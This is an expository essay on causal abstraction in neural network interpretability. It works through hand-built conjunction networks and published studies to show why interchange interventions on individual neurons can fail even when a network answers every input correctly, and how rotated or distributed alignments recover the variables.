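# Why a network that solves its task perfectly can fail a causal test on its individual neurons

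## How does one test whether a network computes with a given concept?

Causal abstraction is a framework for deciding whether a neural network reaches its answers by the same intermediate steps as a simpler algorithm that a person can read. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what goes on inside trained networks. Anyone with a copy of a network can list its weights and work out every number it produces on a given input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) grant in *Causal Abstraction* that such a list is already a causal account of the network's behaviour, but it doesn't help the reader understand the principles at work. They compare the problem to studying the weather or an economy, where many small quantities interact and useful explanations describe larger-scale ones. Unlike a meteorologist, a researcher studying a network can measure and change every small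 quantity exactly.

A researcher can propose a larger quantity, such as "the first two objects are the same" or "the sum so far", and then test whether the network uses it.

### Neurons and directions

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation vector $h = (h_1, \dots, h_n)$, which the next layer takes as input. A neuron is one entry in this list. It is typically a weighted sum of the previous layer's entries, to which the network may apply a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

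The list is also a point in an $n$-dimensional space. The standard basis is the coordinate system in which each axis is one neuron, but other coordinate systems describe the same point equally well. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$, and a subspace is a set of such combinations that an experimenter can read and change together.

Training constrains a network's outputs but largely leaves open what its hidden units, the ones between input and output, compute. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988) remarked in *Proper treatment of connectionism* that these units are never "told" what their values should be. Researchers therefore have to find out where, if anywhere, the network represents a concept.

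### A high-level model and its alignment

The proposed explanation is a high-level model, a small causal model with named variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Boolean conjunction as its running example. The inputs $p$ and $q$ are each true (T) or false (F). The intermediate variables $V_1$ and $V_2$ copy $p$ and $q$ respectively, and the output is $V_1 \wedge V_2$, which is true only when both are true.

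Copying an input into an intermediate variable gives the experimenter somewhere to intervene. On the input (F, T), the model outputs F. If one forces $V_1$ to T and leaves everything else alone, the output becomes T, although $p$ is still false. A model with intermediate variables thus predicts what happens in situations that no ordinary input produces.

An alignment pairs each high-level variable with the part of the network hypothesized to carry it. For a variable $X$, it specifies a set of neurons and a function that translates their values into values of $X$. In a conjunction network, the translation is obvious for the inputs and the output. An input of 1 means T, an input of 0 means F, and a positive output means T. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues construct the translation for the neurons in between by running every input through both the network and the high-level model, then labeling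 the values at the chosen neurons with the value $X$ takes on the same input. If two inputs produce identical values at those neurons but different values of $X$, the alignment has already failed.

### The interchange intervention

The experiment itself is the interchange intervention, which many researchers know as activation patching. Take a very simple network for conjunction, with two hidden neurons $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$ and the output $o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.5$. It is right on all four inputs. Align $V_1$ with $h_1$ and $V_2$ with $h_2$. To test the first pairing:

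1. Pick a base input, here (F, T), and a source input, here (T, T).
2. Run the network on the source and store the value of $h_1$, which is 1.
3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite $h_1$ with the stored 1 and let the rest of the computation proceed. The output is $1 + 1 - 1.5 = 0.5$, so the network answers T.
4. Do the same to the high-level model. $V_1$ takes the value T from the source, $V_2$ keeps the value T from the base, and the model predicts T.

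The two agree, which is informative because both would have given F without the swap. The inserted value comes from a real run because the translation function covers only numbers that some input produces. An arbitrary number such as 37 in $h_1$ would not correspond to any value of $V_1$.

A single pair of inputs may not show which value a location carries. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, $x + y + z$, and the hypothesis that it first computes $x + y$ at some location. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), swapping that location should give $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$. But if the location carries $y + z$ instead, the swap gives $1 + 5 + 6$, which is also 12, because each number in the source exceeds its counterpart by three. With the source changed to (4, 5, 9), the swap gives 12 if the location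 carries $x + y$ and 15 if it carries $y + z$. Without a swap, both orders of addition give the same output on every input.

### Scoring an alignment

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. For one variable $V$ and a set $D$ of base–source pairs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\, \mathcal{N}_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b) = \mathcal{B}_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) \,\big].$$

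Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, with its output translated into T or F, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the high-level model. On the source $s$, the aligned neurons take the value $h(s)$ and the variable takes the value $V(s)$. The bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. The general definition in *Causal Abstraction* averages over any chosen distribution of interventions, including interventions that use several sources at once to set several variables.

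Behavioural accuracy is the share of inputs that the network answers correctly without intervention. As Geiger and colleagues note, it is a special case of IIA, because if the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA measures only whether the network's ordinary answers are correct.

The little conjunction network shows how much the choice of pairs matters. It has four inputs and hence sixteen base–source pairs. Suppose someone gets the alignment backwards and pairs $V_1$ with $h_2$. Going through the cases by hand gives these scores for $V_1$:

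| Alignment of $V_1$ | All 16 pairs | The 4 pairs with base = source | The 4 pairs where the swap should change the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| with $h_1$ (correct) | 16 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| with $h_2$ (backwards) | 10 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

A backwards alignment, which is plainly wrong, still scores 62.5%, mostly from pairs on which the correct prediction is that the output doesn't change. To guard against this, Geiger, Lu and colleagues single out "impactful" pairs, those on which the intervention changes the high-level model's output. The backwards alignment scores only 25% on these pairs. An IIA figure is hard to interpret without knowing which pairs it includes and what a bad alignment would have scored.

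### Constructive causal abstraction

Behind the score stands an exact relation. A high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ is a constructive causal abstraction of a low-level model $\mathcal{L}$, here the network, under a given alignment when

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $I \leftarrow i$ (setting the neurons $I$ to the values $i$) that the alignment can translate. The function $\tau$ is the translation from network values to high-level values. On the left, the experimenter intervenes in the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, he translates the input and the intervention first and then runs the high-level model. Abstracting after intervening has to equal intervening after abstracting.

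In the addition example, the location for $x + y$ may also receive signals from $z$, and its activations may correlate with $z$. Neither fact counts against the hypothesis as long as swapping the activations there transfers $x + y$ and nothing else that affects the answer.

Geiger and colleagues also give an example where the relation holds exactly. In their hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their high-level model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. They set a network's weights by hand so that four neurons in a hidden layer carry the first variable and the other four carry the second. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 base–source pairs for testing a single variable and 531,441 combinations when both variables are set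 at once, each from its own source. Their code confirms that the network and the high-level model agree in every case.

A single disagreement would have refuted the abstraction, but only under that alignment. Another alignment, using different neurons or something other than neurons, might still pass.

### Why not just look for the information?

An older and less demanding method is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. Its three hidden units carry $x + y$, $x + y + z$ and $z$, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. A probe reads $x + y$ off the first unit perfectly, but the unit has no effect on the output. With base input (1, 2, 3) and source input (4, 5, 6), replacing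 the unit's base value with its source value leaves the output at 6. The output would be 12 if the network computed the sum by adding $z$ to the value in that unit.

They found the same gap in a trained model. They took BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not every". They then asked where it represents the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, such as "bread" and "stale bread". Probes detected the relation in nearly every location they examined, but interchange interventions identified only a few.

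### Where the neuron-aligned assumption came from

In their early experiments on BERT, Geiger and colleagues paired each high-level variable with a whole activation vector at a candidate location, meaning a particular layer above a particular word. For each location, they took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly, ran swaps on all one million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap succeeded. BERT, whose behavioural accuracy on the test set was 88.5%, had a sizeable group for nearly all the variables they tried. A weaker network that scored 46.3% had much smaller groups. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the result is partial, because the explanation holds only within those groups.

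The papers' formal definition of constructive abstraction, which comes from Beckers and Halpern's 2019 theory, sorts the low-level variables into separate cells, one for each high-level variable. If the low-level variables are neurons, then no neuron can belong to two concepts. This kind of alignment is neuron-aligned, or "localist" in the papers' terms. The usual form of intervention also favors this kind of alignment, because overwriting a neuron replaces everything it carries. An experimenter who works neuron by neuron therefore cannot change one concept without also changing another that shares the neuron.

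Swapping a whole vector hardly depends on this assumption, because the same vector is copied whichever axes describe it. The assumption matters when two variables share a layer and the experimenter has to divide the layer between them. Dividing it neuron by neuron is also laborious. If each of sixteen neurons can go to the first variable, the second or neither, there are $3^{16}$ possible divisions, about 43 million. Geiger, Wu and colleagues object to the amount of computation such brute-force searches need, and they also see no reason to accept the assumption in advance.

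The contrary view predates these experiments. *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the two-volume work of the research group around David Rumelhart and James McClelland, argued for networks in which many units together represent each thing and each unit helps represent many things. Geiger and colleagues trace to Smolensky's chapter in that work, on the neural and conceptual interpretation of such models, the idea that a distributed representation is a pattern, a linear combination of unit vectors, and that its structure may become readable only in a basis other than the standard one. Smolensky's *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987) placed concepts at the level of patterns of activity over many units and treated a single unit as representing something finer-grained than a concept.

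Two neurons are enough to see what he meant. Let one concept be the pattern (0.6, 0.8) and another the pattern (−0.8, 0.6), and let the layer hold an amount $a$ of the first and $b$ of the second. Then

$$h_1 = 0.6a - 0.8b, \qquad h_2 = 0.8a + 0.6b.$$

Neither neuron carries either concept by itself, but the direction $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$ gives exactly $a$ and $-0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$ gives exactly $b$, so the layer preserves both. A distributed alignment assigns each variable a subspace, here one of these two directions, so both neurons can contribute to both variables. An experimenter who works in the standard basis and raises $h_1$ by one unit raises $a$ by 0.6 and lowers $b$ by 0.8. The conjunction network that Geiger, Wu and colleagues use to argue against neuron-aligned testing mixes its two inputs this way.

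## How can a network be right on every input and still fail on its neurons?

Conjunction has only four possible inputs, so one can check a small network for it completely, inside and out, with a pocket calculator. Geiger and colleagues built one for this purpose, with two hidden neurons and no activation function, so that every step up to the final yes or no is a weighted sum:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8.$$

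The network answers "true" if $o$ is positive. The cosine of 20° is about 0.94 and the sine about 0.34, so $h_1$ is mostly $x_1$ with some of $x_2$ subtracted, and $h_2$ is mostly $x_2$ with some of $x_1$ added. Geometrically, the weights rotate the point $(x_1, x_2)$ by 20° around the origin.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output $o$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.80 | false |
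| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

All four answers are correct, although the last one only just clears the threshold.

### Swapping the neurons

The natural alignment pairs $V_1$, the copy of the first input, with $h_1$, and $V_2$ with $h_2$. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and $h_1$ in the base run is replaced with its value from the source run. In the high-level model, the same swap takes $V_1$ from the source and leaves $V_2$ at its base value. Both are true, so the output is "true". In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94, so the output is $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8$, or about −0.26, which means "false". The conjunction model is therefore not a constructive abstraction of the network under this alignment.

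The source differs from the base only in $x_1$. When $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 in an ordinary run, it adds 0.94 to $h_1$ and 0.34 to $h_2$. The swap includes the change to $h_1$ but not the change to $h_2$. Adding the missing 0.34 to −0.26 gives 0.08, the network's ordinary output on (1, 1).

Geiger and colleagues show this one failure. The rest is arithmetic on their weights. There are 16 base–source pairs for each of the two variables, 32 swaps in all, but every swap leaves the layer with $h_1$ from one input and $h_2$ from another, so a grid of 16 outputs covers everything:

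| | $h_2$ from (0, 0) | $h_2$ from (0, 1) | $h_2$ from (1, 0) | $h_2$ from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ from (0, 0) | −1.80 | −0.86 | −1.46 | −0.52 |
| $h_1$ from (0, 1) | −2.14 | −1.20 | −1.80 | −0.86 |
| $h_1$ from (1, 0) | −0.86 | 0.08 | −0.52 | 0.42 |
| $h_1$ from (1, 1) | −1.20 | −0.26 | −0.86 | 0.08 |

The high-level model predicts "true" in four of these cells, those where $h_1$ comes from an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $h_2$ from an input with $x_2 = 1$. Three of the four are positive, but the fourth is the −0.26. The other twelve are negative, as they should be. Each cell occurs twice among the 32 swaps, once in the test of $V_1$ and once in the test of $V_2$, so the network agrees with the high-level model on 30 of the 32 swaps and its IIA is 93.75%.

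The second miss puts the layer in the same state as the first, but it looks different. The base is (1, 1), the source is (0, 1) and the experimenter swaps $h_2$. Both inputs have $x_2 = 1$, so the swap should change nothing. But part of the base's $h_2$ came from $x_1$, which the experimenter didn't mean to touch. The swap removes that part and flips the answer from true to false.

One of the 30 successes is also partly luck, because two errors cancel. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), swapping $h_1$ gives 0.08 and the correct answer "true". The swap again fails to add 0.34 to $h_2$, but it also removes the 0.34 that $x_2$ had subtracted from $h_1$, since the source has $x_2 = 0$.

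A score of 93.75%, or 30 of 32 pairs, is less impressive than it sounds, because an experimenter who swaps nothing still agrees with the high-level model on 24 pairs, those on which the output shouldn't change. Exchanging the two neurons' roles, so that $V_1$ goes with $h_2$ and $V_2$ with $h_1$, gives 22, which is worse than swapping nothing. Leaving a neuron unassigned or assigning both to the same variable doesn't raise the score above 30 either, so 30 is the best score that any division of the neurons can reach.

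### Turning the layer back

If the trouble is that the weights turned the inputs by 20°, the obvious remedy is to turn the hidden layer by −20° before reading it:

$$y_1 = 0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,h_1 + 0.94\,h_2.$$

Substituting the definitions of $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$, and these equalities are exact if we keep all the decimals. The layer keeps the two inputs separate, along two perpendicular directions that are not the neurons' axes.

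One can intervene on these directions too. Geiger and colleagues call the operation a distributed interchange intervention. With $R$ for the rotation, $b$ for the base and $s$ for the source, a swap of $y_1$ is

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} y_1(s) \\ y_2(b) \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = Rh.$$

The experimenter rotates both activation vectors, takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base, then rotates the result back into the neuron coordinates that the rest of the network uses. For base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the rotated vectors are again (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate changes only one variable and gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives new values for both neurons, $h_1 = 0.60$ and $h_2 = 1.28$. The output is 0.08 and the answer is "true", as the high-level model predicts.

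With $V_1$ aligned to $y_1$ and $V_2$ to $y_2$, all 32 swaps agree. Plotted in the plane, the hidden states of the four ordinary inputs are the corners of a square tilted by 20°. Swapping along the square's sides always leads from one corner to another, so the resulting state also occurs in ordinary runs. Swapping along the neurons' axes usually leads to a point off the corners. One such swap gives (0.60, 0.94), which is on the wrong side of the line where the output changes sign.

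Geiger and colleagues conclude that their first, negative result was "spurious", since nothing had justified the choice of basis. The neuron-aligned alignment does fail, and no later discovery changes that, but its failure doesn't show that the conjunction model is the wrong account of the network.

### What the output threshold hides

A neuron can mix two variables and still pass the neuron test if the mixing is slight. If we replace the 20° in the network by an angle $\theta$ and change nothing else, the output on (1, 1) is $2\cos\theta - 1.8$, which is positive for angles up to about 25.8°. The network gets the other three inputs right at every angle. The grid cell that failed at 20°, with $h_1$ from (1, 1) and $h_2$ from (0, 1), has output $2\cos\theta - \sin\theta - 1.8$, which stays positive only up to about 9.8°.

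So there are two regimes in which the network never makes a mistake:

- Below 9.8°, all 32 neuron swaps agree.
- Between 9.8° and 25.8°, exactly 30 of 32 agree, whatever the angle.

At 5°, $h_1 = 0.996x_1 - 0.087x_2$. The neuron carries a measurable amount of the second input, but too little to push any swap across the threshold. The conjunction model is then an exact constructive abstraction with one neuron for each variable. This is because, under the formal definition, several values of a neuron can stand for the same value of a variable, so 0.996 and 0.909 both translate to "true". As the mixing grows, the score drops only once, by two swaps at 9.8°, and then stays constant until the network starts to get its ordinary answers wrong.

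The threshold matters as much as the angle. If the 20° layer and its mixing stay the same but the threshold drops from 1.8 to 1.5, the neuron test passes on all 32 swaps, because the sum in the cell that failed before, 1.54, is now above the threshold. Any threshold between about 1.28 and 1.88 gives correct answers on all four inputs, but the neurons pass only if it is below 1.54. Two networks with identical hidden layers and identical answers can therefore differ in whether their neurons pass.

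IIA compares final answers, so it detects mixing only when the mixing changes an answer. This makes it a sensible way to test whether the high-level model predicts what the network does, but a poor measure of how purely a neuron represents a concept.

### Inserting a rotation and undoing it

The 20° network is one hand-built example, but the reason it works is general. Suppose a layer computes $h = Wx$ and the next step reads it as $o = w^{\top}h + b$. Choose any invertible matrix $R$. Multiply the first weights by $R$ and the second by its inverse:

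$$h' = RWx, \qquad o' = w^{\top}R^{-1}h' + b = w^{\top}R^{-1}RWx + b = w^{\top}Wx + b = o.$$

The two networks have different hidden activations, but their outputs are equal on every input, including inputs nobody has tried, so no test that only compares outputs can distinguish them.

The 20° network uses only half of this construction. Geiger and colleagues rotated the hidden layer but left the readout weights at 1 and 1, so the raw outputs on (0, 1) and (1, 0) are −1.20 and −0.52. An unrotated network would give the same number for both. The rotation doesn't change the answers after the threshold.

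For a case in which the outputs match as well, take the plain conjunction network with $h_1 = x_1$, $h_2 = x_2$ and $o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.5$, which passes all 32 neuron swaps. Turn its hidden layer by 45° and turn the readout to match. The result is

$$h_1 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad o = \sqrt2\,h_2 - 1.5.$$

The output is still $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$, but the second neuron now carries the sum of the inputs, the first carries their difference, and the readout weight on the first is zero. Swapping $h_1$ therefore never changes the output, while swapping $h_2$ replaces the whole output with the source's. The swaps give the correct output in 12 of 16 cases for each variable, or 24 of 32 in total, which is the same score as swapping nothing. Every other way of dividing the two neurons between the variables also scores 24. Swapping $h_1$ gives the wrong output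 on all four pairs where the swap should change it.

Rotating the layer back by 45° recovers both of the network's inputs and gives 32 of 32. A researcher who saw only the individual neurons' scores would conclude that the network does not represent the two inputs separately. The plain and rotated networks compute the same function in the same number of steps, but the neurons that score perfectly in the plain network score no better in the rotated one than a test without an intervention.

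### The same construction in a language model

Real networks have activation functions, which can break this construction because applying a function to each neuron and then rotating does not in general give the same result as rotating first. However, a large part of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can still be rotated. Each layer uses weight matrices to read from and add to a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one could therefore rotate this vector, together with all the matrices that touch it, without changing what the model does.

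Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that a language model's internal vectors can be rotated without changing its outputs. They multiply the matrix that turns words into vectors by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so every vector starts out rotated. Between blocks the model rescales each vector by its length, and since $Q$ doesn't change lengths, the rescaled vector is the old one rotated. They multiply each block's input matrix by $Q^{\top}$, the inverse of $Q$, which cancels the rotation just before the block does its nonlinear work. They multiply the block's output matrix by $Q$, so that what it adds to the stream is rotated like everything else there. Finally, they multiply the matrix that produces the predictions by $Q^{\top}$, which restores the original outputs.

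The nonlinear step thus receives the same numbers as before. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that $Q$ doesn't have to be compatible with the nonlinearity, because $Q$ never reaches it. For the same reason, the argument applies only to the stream between the blocks, and the hidden units inside a block keep their axes.

Many models use a slightly different rescaling, LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of all coordinates from each of them. That average depends on the choice of coordinates, so an arbitrary rotation would change the result. To avoid this, Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices before they rotate anything, which leaves the model's output unchanged.

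Ashkboos and colleagues used this rotation to make models smaller. They rotate the stream so that most of the signal lies along a few coordinates, then delete the rows and columns that belong to the others. On the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, they removed up to a quarter of the parameters and kept 99% of the original performance on tasks for which the model had received no examples. The deletion only approximates the original model, but the rotation before it preserves the output exactly, in a model of that size as well as in a network of two neurons.

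A researcher can use a random $Q$ to turn one transformer into another that gives the same answers, but whose residual-stream coordinates are all mixtures of the first one's. If a concept sat on a single coordinate in the first model, it will almost certainly be spread over many in the second. Swapping one coordinate at a time will therefore generally give different results in the two models, while swapping a subspace will give the same result if the researcher also rotates the subspace.

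There is also an argument that plain gradient descent does not favor the version with tidy neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) considers networks whose initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent draws from a bell curve. Applying a fixed rotation to such a network's activations does not change the probabilities of the possible courses of training. A rotated solution is then as likely as an unrotated one, and in a layer with hundreds of neurons almost every rotation mixes nearly all of them. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that individual coordinates of trained transformers do stand out. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its steps separately for each coordinate.

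Training is symmetric only under rotations and reflections, and the paper says that an arbitrary linear map would change how training goes. The finished network has a wider symmetry. The matrix $R$ in the derivation above only had to be invertible, so it could also stretch the layer or tilt its axes towards each other. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that a fixed input–output function determines the internal representations only up to an invertible linear transformation. Even the angle between two concepts can therefore differ between sets of weights that produce the same outputs.

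### A mixture that no rotation undoes

A slightly older conjunction network shows why the wider class matters. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, use

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.$$

The network outputs −1 for (0, 0), −0.45 for (0, 1), −0.5 for (1, 0) and 0.05 for (1, 1), so it is right on all four inputs. Each neuron depends mostly on its own input, by nine to one in one neuron and ten to one in the other. The mixing is much weaker than in the 20° network, yet the neuron-aligned IIA is lower, at 81.25% (26 of 32 swaps).

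The network fails because its margin is small. It says "true" only if the two neurons add up to more than 1, and the ordinary input (1, 1) passes by only 0.05, with a sum of 1.05. Combining $h_1$ from (1, 0) with $h_2$ from (0, 1) should also give "true", but the sum is 0.95. Two other combinations that should give "true" add up to exactly 1.00, so they fail too. These three cells of the grid, each counted twice, make up the six failures. In four of the six, the sum of exactly 1 gives an output of zero, so the score would be 30 of 32 if the network counted zero as true.

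Rotating the axes, which worked before, fails here. As $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1, the hidden state moves by (0.45, 0.05), and as $x_2$ does, it moves by (0.05, 0.5). The angle between these two movements is about 78°. A rotation keeps the axes at right angles, so it can't line them up with both movements at once. Checking all possible angles confirms that no rotation passes the test in some other way either. A small turn fixes one or the other of the two tied combinations, depending on its direction, but no angle fixes both, and none raises the 0.95 above 1.

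Inverting the weight matrix, on the other hand, recovers the inputs:

$$x_1 \approx 2.25h_1 - 0.22h_2, \qquad x_2 \approx -0.22h_1 + 2.02h_2.$$

If one converts the layer to these coordinates, swaps there and converts back, every swap agrees.

| Alignment in the 2022 network | Swaps that agree |
|---|---|
| $V_1$ with $h_1$, $V_2$ with $h_2$ | 26 of 32 |
| Roles of the neurons exchanged | 26 of 32 |
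| Best rotation | 28 of 32 |
| Inverse of the weight matrix | 32 of 32 |

The alignment in the second row pairs each variable with the wrong neuron, the one that gives it a tenth of the weight, but it scores the same as the sensible alignment. Under both alignments, the network outputs "true" after a swap only if both neurons come from (1, 1), so both get the same number of cases wrong. In this network, a score of 81.25% is therefore not evidence that $h_1$ has more to do with the first input than with the second.

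The 2023 paper defines distributed interchange interventions for any invertible function. Geiger and colleagues then use only rotations, noting that more general functions would also be well defined but harder to implement efficiently. This restriction may matter little for most of their purposes. But in the 2022 network, a search over rotations would get no higher than 28 of 32 and would wrongly suggest, as the neuron test did in the 20° network, that the two inputs have no clean representation in the layer.

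The 2022 paper had a different goal and changed the network itself. A single step of a training method built on interchange interventions brought IIA to 100%. Each neuron still receives 0.05 of the other input under the new weights, but the margin is larger. This again shows that a network can pass the test even when its neurons mix the inputs.

### Variables that only copy the inputs

The successes of both conjunction networks are less informative than their failures, because $V_1$ and $V_2$ are copies of the inputs. Once a change of coordinates has recovered $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the layer, swapping the first coordinate produces the exact hidden state that the network would have on the input $(s_1, b_2)$, with the first entry from the source and the second from the base. The network then gives its ordinary answer to that input, which is correct and matches the high-level model's prediction.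 The score of 32 of 32 could therefore have been predicted without any experiment on the hidden layer, because it was already known that the network gets every input right and that its first layer is invertible.

The same reasoning would apply to any two-input task and any later layers, as long as the network's answers were correct. So the rotated test shows that the neuron-aligned test failed because of its choice of coordinates, but not that the network has formed an intermediate concept, since this task has none.

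*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a somewhat better example, in which the high-level variables are not copies of inputs. The task is hierarchical equality again, with four bits in place of the shapes and an answer of 1 for "true". The high-level variables $B_1$ and $B_2$ represent whether the first and second pairs match. The paper uses a small circuit with two intermediate nodes, $D_1$ and $D_2$. $D_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches. $D_2$ is the final answer, computed from all four bits, and the output copies it.

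Suppose we align $B_1$ with $D_1$ and $B_2$ with $D_2$, and test all 256 base–source pairs for each variable. Swapping in the source's value of $D_1$ has no effect on the output, while swapping in its value of $D_2$ makes the circuit output the source's answer, much as with the two neurons of the 45° network. Half of the swaps agree (256 of 512), which is no better than chance, even though the circuit answers every input correctly.

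Recoding the two nodes fixes this. Let $B_1$ equal $D_1$, and let $B_2$ be 1 if $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and 0 if they differ. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$, the final answer, is 1 exactly when both pairs match or neither does, so comparing them shows whether the second pair matches. The recoding loses no information, because $B_1$ and $B_2$ determine $D_1$ and $D_2$. The recoded circuit is identical to the high-level model, so every swap gives the same result in both. To change $B_1$ while holding $B_2$ fixed, the experimenter has to change both original nodes, just as he had to change both neurons in the 20° network.

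This time the recovered variables are relations between inputs. But the circuit computes $D_2$ directly from the four bits, without using $D_1$. This is a reason to doubt that the circuit first compares the bits within each pair and then compares the results, even though the recoded variables pass every test.

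## What does perfect accuracy show about the inside of a network?

If a network is right on every ordinary input, we know its answer for every hidden state that an input can produce. But an interchange intervention often creates a state that no input produces. In the 20° network, swapping one neuron's value produced the hidden state (0.60, 0.94), and the network's four correct answers don't determine its output for that state.

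Accuracy does determine the result of one kind of swap. If the experimenter replaces a whole layer's values with those from the source, and no connection bypasses that layer, the rest of the network does exactly what it does on the source and gives the source's answer. So any high-level model whose only intermediate variable is the final answer passes automatically.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, further until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of a layer under which swapping values between inputs has the effect that a high-level model predicts. A high-level model with only the complete sum $x + y + z$, which they call trivial, scored perfectly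 at every layer, even the first four, where $x$, $y$ and $z$ were still separate. Models with a partial sum describe the computation more specifically, and they did worse. In the middle layers $x + y$ fit better than $y + z$ or $x + z$, but none of the three fit perfectly, although the network never gave a wrong answer.

### What the layers have to keep apart

Suppose a network has no skip connections, which carry values past a layer. Let $h(x)$ be the state of a layer on input $x$ and $g$ the rest of the network, so the answer is $g(h(x))$. Two inputs with the same state get the same answer, so if the network is perfectly accurate, every layer must produce different states for inputs with different correct answers. In a transformer, the whole residual stream must do this at every depth, but a single block can drop information because the stream carries it past the block.

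This is a weak requirement. Adding three numbers from 1 to 10 has 1,000 inputs but only 28 possible answers, so a layer has to keep 28 groups of inputs apart and can treat all inputs within a group alike. Conjunction needs only two groups, and one hidden neuron is enough for it:

$$h = x_1 + x_2, \qquad o = h - 1.5.$$

Apart from a change of scale, this is the 45° network without its first neuron, which had no effect on the output. It is right on all four inputs. But (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give $h = 1$, while $V_1$ is false for (0, 1) and true for (1, 0), so no function of $h$, linear or not, can compute $V_1$. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the layer contains $V_1$, let alone that $V_1$ has its own neuron.

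Networks that give the same answers can sometimes be told apart by recording their internal units. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares two noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that give each answer with the same probability at a fixed delay after the input. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four does so after about four trials. For some networks in the paper, however, even arbitrarily long recordings leave part of the mechanism undetermined.

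*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in two-layer linear networks, even certain minimum-norm solutions, roughly those that solve the task with the smallest numbers, determine the hidden representation only up to a rotation. They therefore don't determine what each neuron represents.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Interventions can rule out some explanations of how a network works, but they may still leave many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that a computer can list the candidate explanations. Each network receives two bits, has two hidden layers of $k$ neurons and learns a logic gate, such as AND, OR or XOR (true if exactly one input is true).

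They looked for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they listed subsets of the network's neurons and connections and kept those that gave the correct answer on every input by themselves. They then labeled each neuron in such a circuit with logic gates that matched its values. In the algorithm-first search, they wrote down formulas for the task, paired the intermediate gates with groups of neurons, and ran interchange interventions. They kept only the pairings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

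One XOR network with three neurons per hidden layer had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 possible labelings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas on this network, and both passed, with 159 perfect alignments between them.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. From $k = 2$ to $k = 5$, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one labeled circuit.

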